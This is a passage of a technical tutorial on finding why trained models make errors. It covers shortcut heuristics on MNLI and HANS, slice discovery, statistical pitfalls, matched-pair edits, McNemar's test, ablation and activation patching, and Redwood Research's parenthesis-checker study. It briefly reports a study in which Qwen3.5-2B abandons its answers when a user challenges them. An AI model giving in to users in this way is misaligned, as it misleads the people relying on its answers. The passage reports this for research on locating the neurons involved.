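Models trained on the same data can have very different error rates on some kinds of input. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples stayed between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, while accuracy on subject–object swaps ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent. A confidence interval calculated from the inputs to a single model doesn't include this variation between training runs.

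Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) found similar variation inside one trained BERT in *The Heuristic Core*. They replaced the outputs of about half its components with their averages, choosing the half in 12 different ways. All the reduced networks stayed within 3 points of the full model on MNLI, but they failed in different HANS buckets. One scored 41.4 percent on subject–object swaps and 18.0 percent on clauses after "if", while another scored 19.5 and 50.2 percent respectively. The buckets therefore seem to depend on partly different components.

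A model may also score better on a bucket of inputs whose correct answer is "no" just because its threshold has shifted. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that, for each heuristic, models that did better on the HANS pairs that violate it tended to do worse on the pairs that follow it. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports such a shift in GPT-4o. Without any training examples, GPT-4o scored 82 percent on HANS, against 52 percent for a BERT trained on MNLI. Adding a formal graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised GPT-4o's HANS score to 87 percent but lowered its MNLI score from 91 to 75 percent. The graphs exaggerated small differences in wording and pushed the model towards answering "non-entailment", which raises accuracy on HANS's trick pairs but lowers it elsewhere.

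Larger models still use shortcuts. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested prompted language models for six shortcuts, including the three HANS heuristics, and found that the models often relied on them. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed all nouns from inference questions. Models that answered without first reasoning still kept 36 to 72 percent of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14 to 29 percent on ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool models.

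The models might have memorised MNLI, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new pairs using Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some pairs followed MNLI's style, and others left out its best-known cues. When nouns were removed, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs. When the function words that carry the cues were removed instead, the advantage shifted to the pairs without the cues. Memorisation can't explain this pattern because the pairs didn't exist when the models were trained.

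### Regression and decision trees

Ten yes/no properties give 1,024 possible buckets, most of which would contain too few inputs to be useful. A logistic regression estimates one weight for each property instead:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability of an error, and each x is 1 if the input has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The weight b₁ is the change in the log-odds of an error when the first property is present and the others stay the same.

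A regression that adds up weights can miss errors that depend on a combination of properties. Suppose a model answers "balanced" if a string passes either of the two depth conditions. Of the 64 strings, it is wrong on the 30 that fail exactly one condition and right on the 34 that fail neither or both. To fit the 30 errors, each failed condition must by itself raise the log-odds of an error from below zero to above zero. Two failures together then raise the log-odds further, so the regression wrongly predicts errors on the strings that fail both.

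One solution is to add an interaction, a term that multiplies two properties together. Min and colleagues pooled GPT-4o's answers with the correct ones and used an interaction to find that the similarity between the two sentences' graphs had a stronger effect on the model's answers than on the correct ones. A different problem occurs on structured tasks when a property predicts errors perfectly, because its best-fitting weight is infinite. A penalty on large weights keeps the estimates finite.

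A decision tree finds combinations of properties automatically. It splits the inputs on the property that best separates errors from correct answers, then repeats the process within each group. For the model that accepts strings meeting either condition, the first split might be on whether the string ends at depth zero. The error rate is 75 percent for the 20 strings that do and 34 percent for the 44 that don't. Splitting each group again on whether the string falls below zero gives four buckets, each with an error rate of either 0 or 100 percent. A tree with too many splits will also fit chance errors, so it needs to be tested on inputs that weren't used to build it.

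Trees can also describe what happens inside a network. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a list of two-part conditions. Each formula had ten conditions and up to five variables, so there were at most 32 possible assignments. The model was 99.76 percent accurate. Its first layer appeared to group the symbols into conditions, and 34 neurons in the second layer appeared to check sets of assignments.

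For each neuron, Palumbo and colleagues fitted a tree that used which of the 32 assignments satisfied the formula to predict whether the neuron would be strongly active. They compared the trees with simpler rules under which a neuron is active if any assignment on a list satisfies the formula. The trees were wrong about one or more of the 34 neurons on at most 18.2 percent of formulas, and the simpler rules on at most 30.9 percent. (These figures are upper 95 percent confidence limits.) But the simpler rules were better at predicting the model's final answer, with at most 0.29 percent mismatches, compared with at most 1.28 percent for the trees.

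The better description therefore depends on whether the aim is to explain the neurons or the answers. Neither result is much evidence about errors. The model is wrong on only 0.24 percent of formulas, so a program that always solved 2-SAT correctly would match its answers about as well as the simpler rules do, but would predict none of its errors.

### Automated slice discovery

If nobody has a good list of candidate properties, software can search for buckets with high error rates, which machine-learning researchers call slices. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) introduced Slice Finder, a tool that starts with slices defined by one condition, such as a single value of one feature, and then combines conditions. It keeps slices where the model does much worse than elsewhere and the difference is statistically significant. Unlike the buckets at the ends of a decision tree,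 these slices can overlap. *AutoSlicer* (2022) also sets a minimum slice size, which shortens the search.

Images and ordinary text have no ready-made list of features, so some methods represent each input as a vector and group inputs that have similar vectors and similar errors. *CASPER* (2026) describes a method that then picks the closest match for each group from a set of candidate phrases. The number of groups strongly affects the quality of the groups, but *CB-SLICE* (2026) notes that researchers often choose it by rule of thumb.

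Someone still has to work out what the inputs in a slice have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a study of image classifiers, found that different people formed different hypotheses from the same slice. Even when a description fitted most of the images in a slice, the model didn't necessarily do badly on other images that fitted it. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Wald and colleagues instead had software choose which examples a person should label as inside or outside a slice. For one slice of a toxic-comment dataset, 250 of a possible 12,504 labels were enough to identify the slice's members with 85.8 percent accuracy.

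On structured tasks, a researcher can avoid much of this guesswork by defining each slice with a short program. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model write such programs for MNLI. Each one checks for a surface pattern, such as a negation in the hypothesis. Their system kept patterns that were associated with the same label in two parts of the data. It then tested whether the classifier chose that label unusually often on inputs that had the pattern but a different correct label. Finally, it edited the pattern out to see whether the prediction changed.

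Ten patterns, including versions of lexical overlap, reached the tests on classifiers. Nine affected BERT's predictions, and six affected those of RoBERTa, a similar model. One pattern raised the odds of its label tenfold in the data but didn't pass the tests on either classifier. A shortcut in the data is therefore only a possible explanation for a model's errors.

No search can find a failure that the test data doesn't contain. *GH-ESD* (2025) describes this as a basic limit of slice discovery. A test-data generator makes it easier to fill gaps in the data, but only for the properties its programmer thought to vary.

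### Statistical traps

Testing many buckets produces false alarms. At the usual 5 percent significance level, 100 buckets with no real difference will give five "significant" results on average, and the chance of at least one is 99.4 percent if the tests are independent. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 80 comparisons to test whether a model handles text with words removed or shuffled better when the original text was in its training data. Seven of the 95 percent intervals excluded zero, compared with about four expected by chance. If the comparisons were independent, seven or more would occur by chance about one time in ten. The seven differences also went in both directions, and they concluded that there was no evidence of an effect.

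The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 buckets, each needs a p-value below 0.0005. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5 percent, but it can miss real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Ravuru and Srivastava used, is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/m, and accepts that result and all those before it. On average, no more than 5 percent of the accepted results should be false alarms.

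A property that the model doesn't use can look important if it correlates with one that the model does use. If a model follows the equal-numbers rule on strings of length 6, its false positive rate is 19 percent for unbalanced strings that start with an opening parenthesis (5 of 27) and 31 percent for those that start with a closing one (10 of 32). The first symbol seems to matter, although the rule doesn't use it. Splitting the unbalanced strings by whether they have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses removes the difference. The rate is then 100 percent for strings with equal numbers and zero for the rest, whichever symbol comes first.

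In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) compared English words with random strings of the same lengths on tasks such as counting letters. Of 197 comparisons, 25 showed a significant difference after a Bonferroni correction, and random strings were easier in 23 of them. Larni and colleagues attribute this to token length, which averaged 3.2 characters in the English inputs and 1.9 in the random ones. When models counted letters without reasoning first, their accuracy fell from 97.7 percent on one-token English words to 46.2 percent on words of six or more tokens.

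But words with more tokens are usually also longer, and length alone could make counting harder. Random strings were still easier than English words with the same number of tokens, but the strings would also tend to be shorter. Comparing words of the same length but with different numbers of tokens would separate the two explanations.

Inputs from the same template can also make a result look more certain than it is. HANS has 1,000 pairs for each template, and the pairs within a template differ only in vocabulary. If a model fails on one, it will probably fail on most of the others. The sample size for a general claim about a heuristic is therefore closer to five, the number of templates that contradict the heuristic, than to the 5,000 pairs they produce.

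Finally, the bucket with the highest measured error rate usually has a lower one on new data. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 20 percent in each of 100 buckets, and a researcher tests 50 inputs from each. The average bucket will have 10 errors, but the worst will typically have 17 or 18, an error rate of about 35 percent. With 50 new inputs from that bucket, the expected number falls back to 10. If the researcher had changed the model in the meantime, the change would seem to have worked even if it had no effect. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the bucket using one set of inputs and estimating its error rate on another.

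## Isolating one property with matched pairs

Even when a bucket's high error rate persists on fresh inputs, the property that defines the bucket may only be correlated with the cause. For example, a balanced string needs at least 2d symbols to reach depth d, so deep strings tend to be long. The average maximum depth is 2.0 for the five balanced strings of length 6 and 2.8 for the 42 of length 10. If a model fails mostly on deep strings, length could be the cause of the errors.

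Comparing only strings of the same length removes this confound but leaves others. `((()))` is more deeply nested than `()()()`, but it also has a longer run of opening parentheses and fewer parentheses right next to their partners.

A matched pair controls for most other differences between inputs. The researcher takes one string, makes a small edit that changes the chosen property, and gives both versions to the model. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, any difference between the two answers must come from something the edit changed. The researcher still has to find edits that change only one relevant property.

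### Pairs for the parentheses task

Swapping an opening parenthesis with a later closing one keeps the counts equal but lowers the depth by 2 at every position from the first swapped symbol to the one just before the second. If the depth was 0 or 1 anywhere in that stretch, it falls below zero and the string becomes unbalanced; otherwise the string stays balanced.

The table lists the answers that the correct rule and the four wrong rules from the previous section would give for five pairs. "Yes" means "balanced". In each pair, the original string's answer comes first.

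| Edit | Pair | Correct rule | Equal numbers | Never below zero | Opening first | Depth at most 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap that causes a dip | `(())()` → `(()))(` | yes, no | yes, yes | yes, no | yes, yes | yes, no |
| Swap that lowers the peak | `((()))` → `(()())` | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes | no, yes |
| Dip moved to the front | `())(()` → `)(()()` | no, no | yes, yes | no, no | yes, no | no, no |
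| Last symbol reversed | `(())()` → `(())((` | yes, no | yes, no | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, no |
| `()` added at the end | `(())` → `(())()` | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |

The first four pairs distinguish all five rules. None of the rules predicts a change in the last row, so a model whose answer changes there must be using something else.

One possible cause is the averaging head from the first section, whose neuron pushes towards "unbalanced" only when the average is above 0.1. The string `(()(` ends at depth 2, and adding eight copies of `()` brings its length to 20 and the average down to 0.1, which makes the neuron inactive. A string that ends at depth 4 would have to reach length 40 before the neuron became inactive. If the cause were instead poorly fitted vectors for late positions, both strings should start to fail at about the same length. The pairs can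 therefore help separate two explanations that error rates by length could not. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, found this kind of mistake in real models, which closed a nested Python list as if it were flat when the list was long enough.

Moving a dip without changing the first or last symbol, as in `())(()()` → `()())(()`, tests whether a model checks every position equally well. A trained network might miss late dips if it used the two-layer averaging scheme from the first section, which *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) also describes. In that scheme, a dip to −1 gives an average of −1/3 at position 3 but only −1/31 at position 31.

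Tasks with several kinds of bracket allow other edits. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses two kinds, and each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. With round and square brackets, swapping the last two symbols of `([])` gives `([)]`. This string is unbalanced, but each kind of bracket still has equal numbers of opening and closing symbols, and its depth never falls below zero. A model that keeps a separate count for each kind would therefore accept the string.

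A program can generate many such pairs. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses 1,024 random pairs of bracket strings, each 32 symbols long. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes a related method that often starts from a balanced string and swaps or reverses parentheses at random positions. The resulting strings are harder test cases than strings generated by coin flips, but making several random edits at once doesn't isolate one property.

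### McNemar's test

Suppose a researcher makes the same kind of edit to 200 strings and gets these results:

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the edit | 120 | 38 |
| Wrong before the edit | 6 | 36 |

The edit turned 38 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right. If it made no difference to accuracy, each of these 44 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

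(38 − 6)² / (38 + 6) = 1,024 / 44 = 23.3

A value this large would occur by chance about 1.4 times in a million. The other 156 pairs don't affect the statistic because they don't favour either direction, but they do affect the drop in accuracy, which is (38 − 6)/200, or 16 percentage points. With 156,000 unchanged pairs, the statistic would still be 23.3, but the drop would be only 0.02 points. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) also uses the ratio of the two kinds of change, which is 38/6, or 6.3, here.

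A test that ignored the pairing would compare 158 right answers out of 200 with 126 out of 200 and give a chi-squared statistic of only 12.4. Pairing helps because some strings are hard in both versions and others are easy in both, and McNemar's test removes this variation. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar advantage for two models tested on the same questions. Across 40 comparisons, the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

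When there are few changes, the conclusion can depend on which version of McNemar's test is used. For 7 changes in one direction and 1 in the other, the exact version gives a p-value of 0.070. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from that value, giving 0.039. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) recommend the mid-p version in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. Its false alarm rate stayed below 5 percent in all 9,595 scenarios they checked.

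The test can mislead when the edit changes the correct answer. A model that always answers "balanced" is right on every balanced string and wrong on every version with a dip. For 200 pairs, the statistic would be 200, even though the edit never changed the model's answer. Comparing the yes–no gap before and after the edit works better here. A constant lean towards yes adds the same amount to both gaps, so subtracting one from the other removes it.

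### Why margins show more than answers

An edit can have a large effect on a model without changing its answer. Suppose the original margins are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and an edit lowers each by 1. A tenth of the answers would become wrong. With 20 pairs, that is about two answers, too few for McNemar's test to detect the effect, but the margin would fall in all 20.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the same advice for experiments inside the network. When many components contribute to an answer, measuring accuracy can make an important one look irrelevant because its contribution doesn't cross the threshold for changing the answer. It can also attribute the whole change to whichever component happens to push the answer over that threshold.

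Margins can mislead too, because anything that disrupts the model in general tends to bring its logits closer together. This moves a negative margin towards zero, which looks like an improvement, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend also checking the logit or log-probability of each answer.

### From linguistics to one-token edits

Matched pairs of this kind come from linguistics, where they are called minimal pairs. For example, "The cats annoy Tim" is grammatical and "The cats annoys Tim" is not, and they differ only in the form of the verb. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) defines a minimal pair more formally as two strings that express the same message, one grammatical and the other with exactly one error. "The moon emerges" and "A moons emerge" don't qualify, because the second string has several errors.

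Linzen and colleagues used such pairs in 2016 to study how neural networks handle subject–verb agreement. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to 67 types of contrast in English, with 1,000 generated pairs for each. The two sentences in a pair have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item, and a model is right if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. GPT-2 was right on 81.5 percent of pairs, and individual people on 88.6 percent.

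*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar idea to ten existing datasets, including reading comprehension and film reviews. Experts made small changes to test items, usually ones that changed the correct answer. Adversarial examples, by contrast, change the model's answer while the correct one stays the same. Accuracy was up to 25 percent lower on the changed items. Gardner and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of groups in which the model gets every version right. A model that always outputs "balanced" would have 50 percent accuracy but zero consistency on pairs of one balanced and one unbalanced string.

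They wrote the edits by hand because a program that reliably changes the correct answer in ordinary text would usually need to be able to do the task already. Structured tasks avoid this difficulty because the same rule labels both the original and the edited version. Gao and colleagues, for example, built 20 tasks in which a model must choose between two ways to continue some Python code. In one, the prompts differ only in whether a string opens with a single or a double quotation mark, and the model has to close it with the same kind.

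### How edits go wrong

Swapping two parentheses in a pretrained model's prompt could also change the number of tokens, because many tokenizers merge neighbouring symbols. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using quotation marks that directly follow a parenthesis, since their tokenizer always treated those two characters as one token. However, keeping the token count fixed can mean letting other parts of the prompt vary. When Zhang and colleagues built reference prompts by changing the names in a sentence, they required equal token lengths and allowed the words for objects and places to change as well.

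Adding symbols also shifts whatever comes after them. Putting `()` at the front of a string moves every original parenthesis two places to the right, while putting it at the end moves only the end marker, where the model gives its answer. If the error appears only when `()` is added at the front, the shift is a more likely cause than the extra length.

Some edits produce inputs that were rare or absent in training. In Li and colleagues' data, no unbalanced training string had equal counts, so a swap that causes a dip always creates an unfamiliar kind of string. A wrong answer on such a string shows how the model generalizes, but it doesn't show that the model failed to learn its training task. Reversing one parenthesis instead makes the counts unequal, as they were in every unbalanced training string.

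In ordinary language, unnatural edits can also reveal the answer. A crude model can help detect this. On BLiMP, a model that uses only short sequences of words scored 61.2 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so some pairs must contain local clues. *BLiMPPI* (2026), which covers words such as "ever" in many languages, reports a similar check with a model of short character sequences, which scored between 50 and 65 percent on most languages. The study attributes the unusual results for Finnish and Lithuanian partly to a different kind of edit, which produced word combinations that seem never to occur in ordinary text.

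Generated sentences can be odd even before they are edited. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's templates for producing sentences with implausible meanings and too little structural variety. Warstadt and colleagues argue that a sentence such as "Sam ran around some glaciers" does little harm because both members of its pair are equally implausible. That is a good defence of the comparison within each pair, but a model might still handle the same contrast differently in more natural sentences.

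Some properties can't be separated by editing the string. A string's length is the number of opening parentheses plus the number of closing ones, and its final depth is the first number minus the second. Adding an opening parenthesis must therefore change the length, the final depth or both. A string also can't start with a closing parenthesis without its depth falling below zero. Separating such properties requires changing something inside the network, such as the vectors that encode position.

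Other properties change together in some edits but not in others. Turning `((()))` into `(()())` lowers both the maximum depth and the longest run of opening parentheses from 3 to 2. Turning `(()(()))` into `(()()())` also lowers the maximum depth from 3 to 2 but leaves the longest run at 2. If both edits have the same effect on the margin, depth is a better explanation than run length.

When researchers can't generate the inputs, some inputs will have no matching partner. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* paired recordings of the same speaker saying the same words with different emotions. In one collection, 866 of 1,014 clips had a suitable partner, but in another only 474 of 1,000 did. Results from the paired clips might not apply to the rest.

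### Pairs for comparing difficulty and for patching

Researchers sometimes match an error with an unrelated input that the model answers correctly by a similarly small margin. This controls for how close the model was to changing its answer, which helps researchers check whether errors behave differently from other close decisions. However, the two inputs may have nothing else in common. An edited pair controls for the content of the input instead, but its two versions may have very different margins.

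Edited pairs can also be used for activation patching. A researcher runs the model on `(())()` and saves the outputs of its components, then runs it on `(()))(` and records the answer. The researcher then runs the second string again, replacing one component's output with its saved value from the first. If the yes–no gap moves towards its value on the first string, that component's output carries information about the difference between the two strings.

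The choice of edit therefore determines what patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a version about the Louvre locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates the parts that represent the language. Patching won't reveal components that respond the same way to the original and edited prompts.

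Keeping the edit small and the length equal makes patching easier. The two strings above first differ at the fifth symbol, so if a model's attention heads can't attend to later positions, its activations at the first four positions are identical and don't need patching. If the prompts have different lengths, their positions no longer line up. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) deals with this by holding the model's response fixed and matching positions within it.

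Another way to get the second run is to add random noise to the vectors for the important tokens. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares this with swapping in similar tokens. In tests of where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, noise produced peaks in the middle layers two to five times as high as swapping did. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings, and they recommend swapping tokens because the model then gets the kind of input it can already process.

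## Removing and swapping components to find the source of an error

A matched pair can identify which property of an input upsets a model. To find the component behind a particular wrong answer, a researcher has to change something inside the network while it runs. There are several ways to do this, and each answers a slightly different question:

| Method | Inputs needed | What the researcher replaces | Question |
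|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | One | The component's output, with zeros | Does the answer depend on anything this component writes? |
| Mean ablation | One, plus a reference set | The output, with its average over the set | Does the answer depend on how the output varies between inputs? |
| Resample ablation | One, plus others drawn at random | The output, with its value on a random input | Does the answer depend on what the component computes from this particular input? |
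| Optimal ablation | A task dataset | The output, with the constant that does least damage | How much does the model lose even with the best constant? |
| Activation patching | A pair | The output, with its value on the other input | Does the component carry the difference between the two inputs? |
| Path patching | A pair | The same, but only where one later component reads it | By which route does the difference reach the answer? |
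| Direct logit attribution | One | Nothing | How much does the component add directly to the margin? |

### Choosing the replacement value

Zero ablation is the simplest and most disruptive kind of ablation. Most components' outputs include a part that is constant across inputs, and later layers adapt to it during training. Setting the output to zero removes this part, so later components receive inputs unlike any that occurred in training, even when the removed component had nothing to do with the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation required keeping more components than mean ablation to maintain good performance.

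Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average, which keeps the part of the output that is the same across inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) takes the average over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. The average may be a value the component never produces. For example, a head that outputs +1 for equal counts and −1 for unequal counts could average close to zero. Resample ablation always uses a real output from another input, but the result depends on which input is drawn, so researchers need to repeat it many times.

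Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with a constant found by training. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes a version in which the constant starts at the mean output and gradient descent adjusts it to lower the model's loss on the task. This is a good way to measure how much the model needs a component, but it is less suitable for explaining errors, because the trained constant could offset a bias towards "yes" that arises elsewhere in the network. Accuracy would then improve even if the removed component had not caused the errors.

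### A worked example

Suppose a small model wrongly labels `())(` balanced, with a margin of −0.5. Three components add up to this margin: a head that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets contributes −1.2, a head that checks whether the running count dips below zero contributes +0.9, and the neurons contribute −0.2. Removing the count head would raise the margin to +0.7 and correct the answer. Removing the neurons would change the margin to −0.3, and removing the dip head would change it to −1.4, so the answer would still be wrong in either case.

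To check whether the count head is to blame, the next table adds two strings that the model gets right. It uses the yes–no gap, which is positive when the model answers "balanced", so the signs for the first string are the reverse of those above. The last two columns give the gap after zero ablation of the count head and after mean ablation, which replaces the head's contribution with its average over the three strings, 0.4.

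| String | Count head | Dip head | Neurons | Original gap | After zero ablation | After mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `())(` (unbalanced) | +1.2 | −0.9 | +0.2 | +0.5, wrong | −0.7, right | −0.3, right |
| `(())` (balanced) | +1.2 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +1.0, right | −0.2, wrong | +0.2, right |
| `(()(` (unbalanced) | −1.2 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −1.4, right | −0.2, right | +0.2, wrong |

Zero-ablating the count head makes the model answer "unbalanced" every time, which removes the false positive but creates a false negative. Mean ablation fixes the error and the model still classifies the balanced string correctly, but it no longer checks the count, so it accepts `(()(`. The count head was working properly, since `())(` has equal counts. The fault is more likely in the dip head, whose contribution of −0.9 is too weak to outweigh the +1.4 from the other two components.

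The arithmetic works only because none of these components uses another's output as input. In a real network, removing a component can also change the outputs of later components.

### Patching in two directions

Suppose a model correctly rejects one unbalanced string and wrongly accepts a similar one. A researcher can copy a component's output from the correct run into the incorrect run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, or do the reverse, which they call noising. The two methods can give different results.

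A model might have two heads that detect dips, with a detection by either enough for the correct answer. On the first string both heads detect the dip and the model answers correctly, while on the second neither does and it answers wrongly. Copying either head's output from the correct run into the wrong one (denoising) fixes the answer. Copying one head's output in the opposite direction (noising) changes nothing, because the other head still detects the dip. If the model instead needs both heads, copying one can't fix the error but can cause one. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore use denoising to test whether the patched components are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising to test whether they are necessary to maintain it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, makes the same distinction and recommends zero ablation only when no suitable pair is available.

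A successful patch can also correct a false positive without locating its cause. If a late component encodes the model's final answer, copying its output from any string that the model rejects will make the model reject the current one too. To check for this, the researcher can copy the same output into a balanced string that the model classified correctly. If the model now rejects that string as well, the patch is probably just transferring the answer "unbalanced".

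An early head can affect the answer directly or through any later component that receives its output. Path patching narrows the search by changing only what one chosen later component receives from that head, leaving the other paths unchanged. It could show, for example, that a wrong depth value causes an error only through one neuron.

Direct logit attribution splits the margin into direct contributions, as in the first section, and takes only one run of the model. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) applied logit-based methods to Llama 3.1 8B and found almost no effect in the first 15 layers, while the last layer alone accounted for about half of the logits studied. It found no clearly specialised heads, either because the method missed them or because this model spreads the computation more widely.

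### What removal does to an error

Removing a component can restore the right answer, leave the answer unchanged or produce a different wrong answer. If it restores the right answer, the component's output was helping to keep the margin negative, but in the worked example this was true of a head that was working correctly. If the answer stays the same, the component may be irrelevant, its effect may have been too small to change the sign of the margin, or another component may have compensated. Measuring the margin as well as the answer shows when the effect was merely too small.

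When a task has more than two possible answers, removing a component can change one wrong answer into another. If a line of code needs four closing parentheses and the model's answer changes from two to three, the component influenced the error but was not its only cause. If the answer changes to something other than a parenthesis, the removal has probably just damaged the model. In some parentheses models, removing a head unexpectedly strengthens the rule that the head seems to signal.

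The same removal also has to be run on matched inputs that the model gets right, because it can damage useful behavior. In *Perturbation Probing* (2026), Qwen3.5-2B gave in on 11 of 30 questions when a user challenged its answer in a later turn, and ablating 20 neurons reduced this to none. But the ablated model also lost much of its useful tendency to correct things within a single turn, and moderately amplifying the neurons improved that correction. Calling them "sycophancy neurons" would therefore describe only one of their effects. With only 30 questions, the true rate of giving in after ablation could still be as high as 10 percent.

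For false positives, the most important matched inputs are the true positives, the yes-inputs that the model answers correctly. Suppose removing a component fixes 120 of 200 false positives. If the removal also breaks 110 of 200 true positives with similar margins, it has mostly moved the threshold. If it breaks only 4, it has probably removed evidence specific to the errors. The AUC gives a second check, because removing misleading evidence should raise it, while lowering every gap by the same amount leaves it unchanged.

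### Separate sources for false positives and false negatives

Suppose removing component A fixes many false positives but no false negatives, and removing component B does the reverse. This doesn't establish that the two kinds of error have separate mechanisms, because A could push every answer towards "yes" and B every answer towards "no". Removing A would then lower the "yes" score relative to the "no" score on every input, and removing B would raise it. A single badly placed threshold on the difference between the scores would produce the same results.

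To rule this out, a researcher needs to show that A pushes harder towards "yes" on the false positives than on correctly rejected no-inputs with the same surface properties. Likewise, B needs to push harder towards "no" on the false negatives than on similar yes-inputs that the model accepts. Removing A should also fix more false positives than subtracting a constant that does equal harm to the true positives, and removing B should fix more false negatives than adding a constant that does equal harm to the true negatives. Removing randomly chosen components of similar size should do worse than removing A or B. All of these tests need inputs that weren't used to select A and B, since the two are usually the most striking of many candidates.

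*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) looked for separate signals of unnecessary calls (false positives) and missed calls (false negatives) in models that decide whether to call an external tool. One or two neurons were enough to detect missed calls, and between 2 and 16 were enough to detect unnecessary ones. But a neuron that can be used to detect an error doesn't necessarily cause it. To change the models' behaviour, the study used thousands of neurons, 3 percent of the total.

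The study compared steering every prompt with steering only those that a detector flagged, or only those known to be failures. Steering only known failures is a weak test of whether missed and unnecessary calls have separate mechanisms. Pushing the missed calls towards "call" and the unnecessary ones towards "don't call" could fix both, even if the two pushes are the same direction with opposite signs. The study also found that turning on step-by-step thinking in Qwen3-4B reduced unnecessary calls but increased missed ones with every style of prompt, which fits a shared threshold.

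### Redwood Research's parenthesis checker

In 2022, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published a detailed account of how a small transformer checks parentheses. The model had three layers, each with two attention heads that could attend in both directions. Its training data was 100,000 strings of up to 40 parentheses, mostly random, with some that other models had misclassified.

The researchers had already studied the model by hand and believed that it tested the two conditions separately. In their hypothesis, a head in the first layer computes, at each position, the share of opening parentheses from there to the end of the string. This head resembles the averaging head in the first section but works from right to left. The neurons in the first two layers turn these shares into test results. One head in the second layer and one in the third pass on whether the whole string has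 equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The other head in the third layer checks for a dip at any position.

Direct logit attribution supported part of this. On strings that failed only the count test, the count head in the last layer pushed towards "unbalanced" and the dip head towards "balanced", as expected. The count head also pushed towards "unbalanced" on strings that had equal counts but started with a closing parenthesis, so it was checking the first symbol as well. These two checks don't fully describe the head, because it still pushed towards "unbalanced" about half the time on strings that passed both and failed only the dip test. The researchers had some early evidence that another head in the second layer detects some dips and passes this information to the count head.

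The researchers tested the hypothesis with causal scrubbing, a form of resample ablation that restricts which inputs may supply the replacement. If a head carries only the result of the count test, its output on any other string with the same result should work equally well. For each string, the researchers took the count heads' outputs from random strings with the same count test result, and the dip head's output from a random string with the same dip test result. They ran everything that the hypothesis treated as unimportant on another random string. If the hypothesis is correct, the model should perform as well as it did before the replacements.

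They measured performance by the loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the correct answer. The share of loss recovered is 100 percent for the original model and zero when its outputs are shuffled randomly among the strings:

| Hypothesis or baseline | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Separate count and dip tests | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
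| The same, with the count heads also checking the first symbol | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Adding how the count heads get their information | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| Adding a position-by-position account of the dip head instead | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| Refined versions of both additions together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Always giving a 26% probability of "balanced" | 0.57 | 87% | 74% |
| Shuffled outputs | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

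The constant guess was not in the original table; its figures are calculated from the share of test strings that were balanced, 26 percent. Redwood's researchers later acknowledged that their most detailed hypothesis did worse than such a guess and that they probably should have included the comparison. The shuffled model is a poor baseline because it often assigns high probability to the wrong answer. By the same formula, a constant guess recovers 87 percent of the loss, so the first hypothesis's 88 percent is barely better than a guess that ignores the string. The 93 percent result is better evidence, since its loss of 0.30 is about half that of the constant guess.

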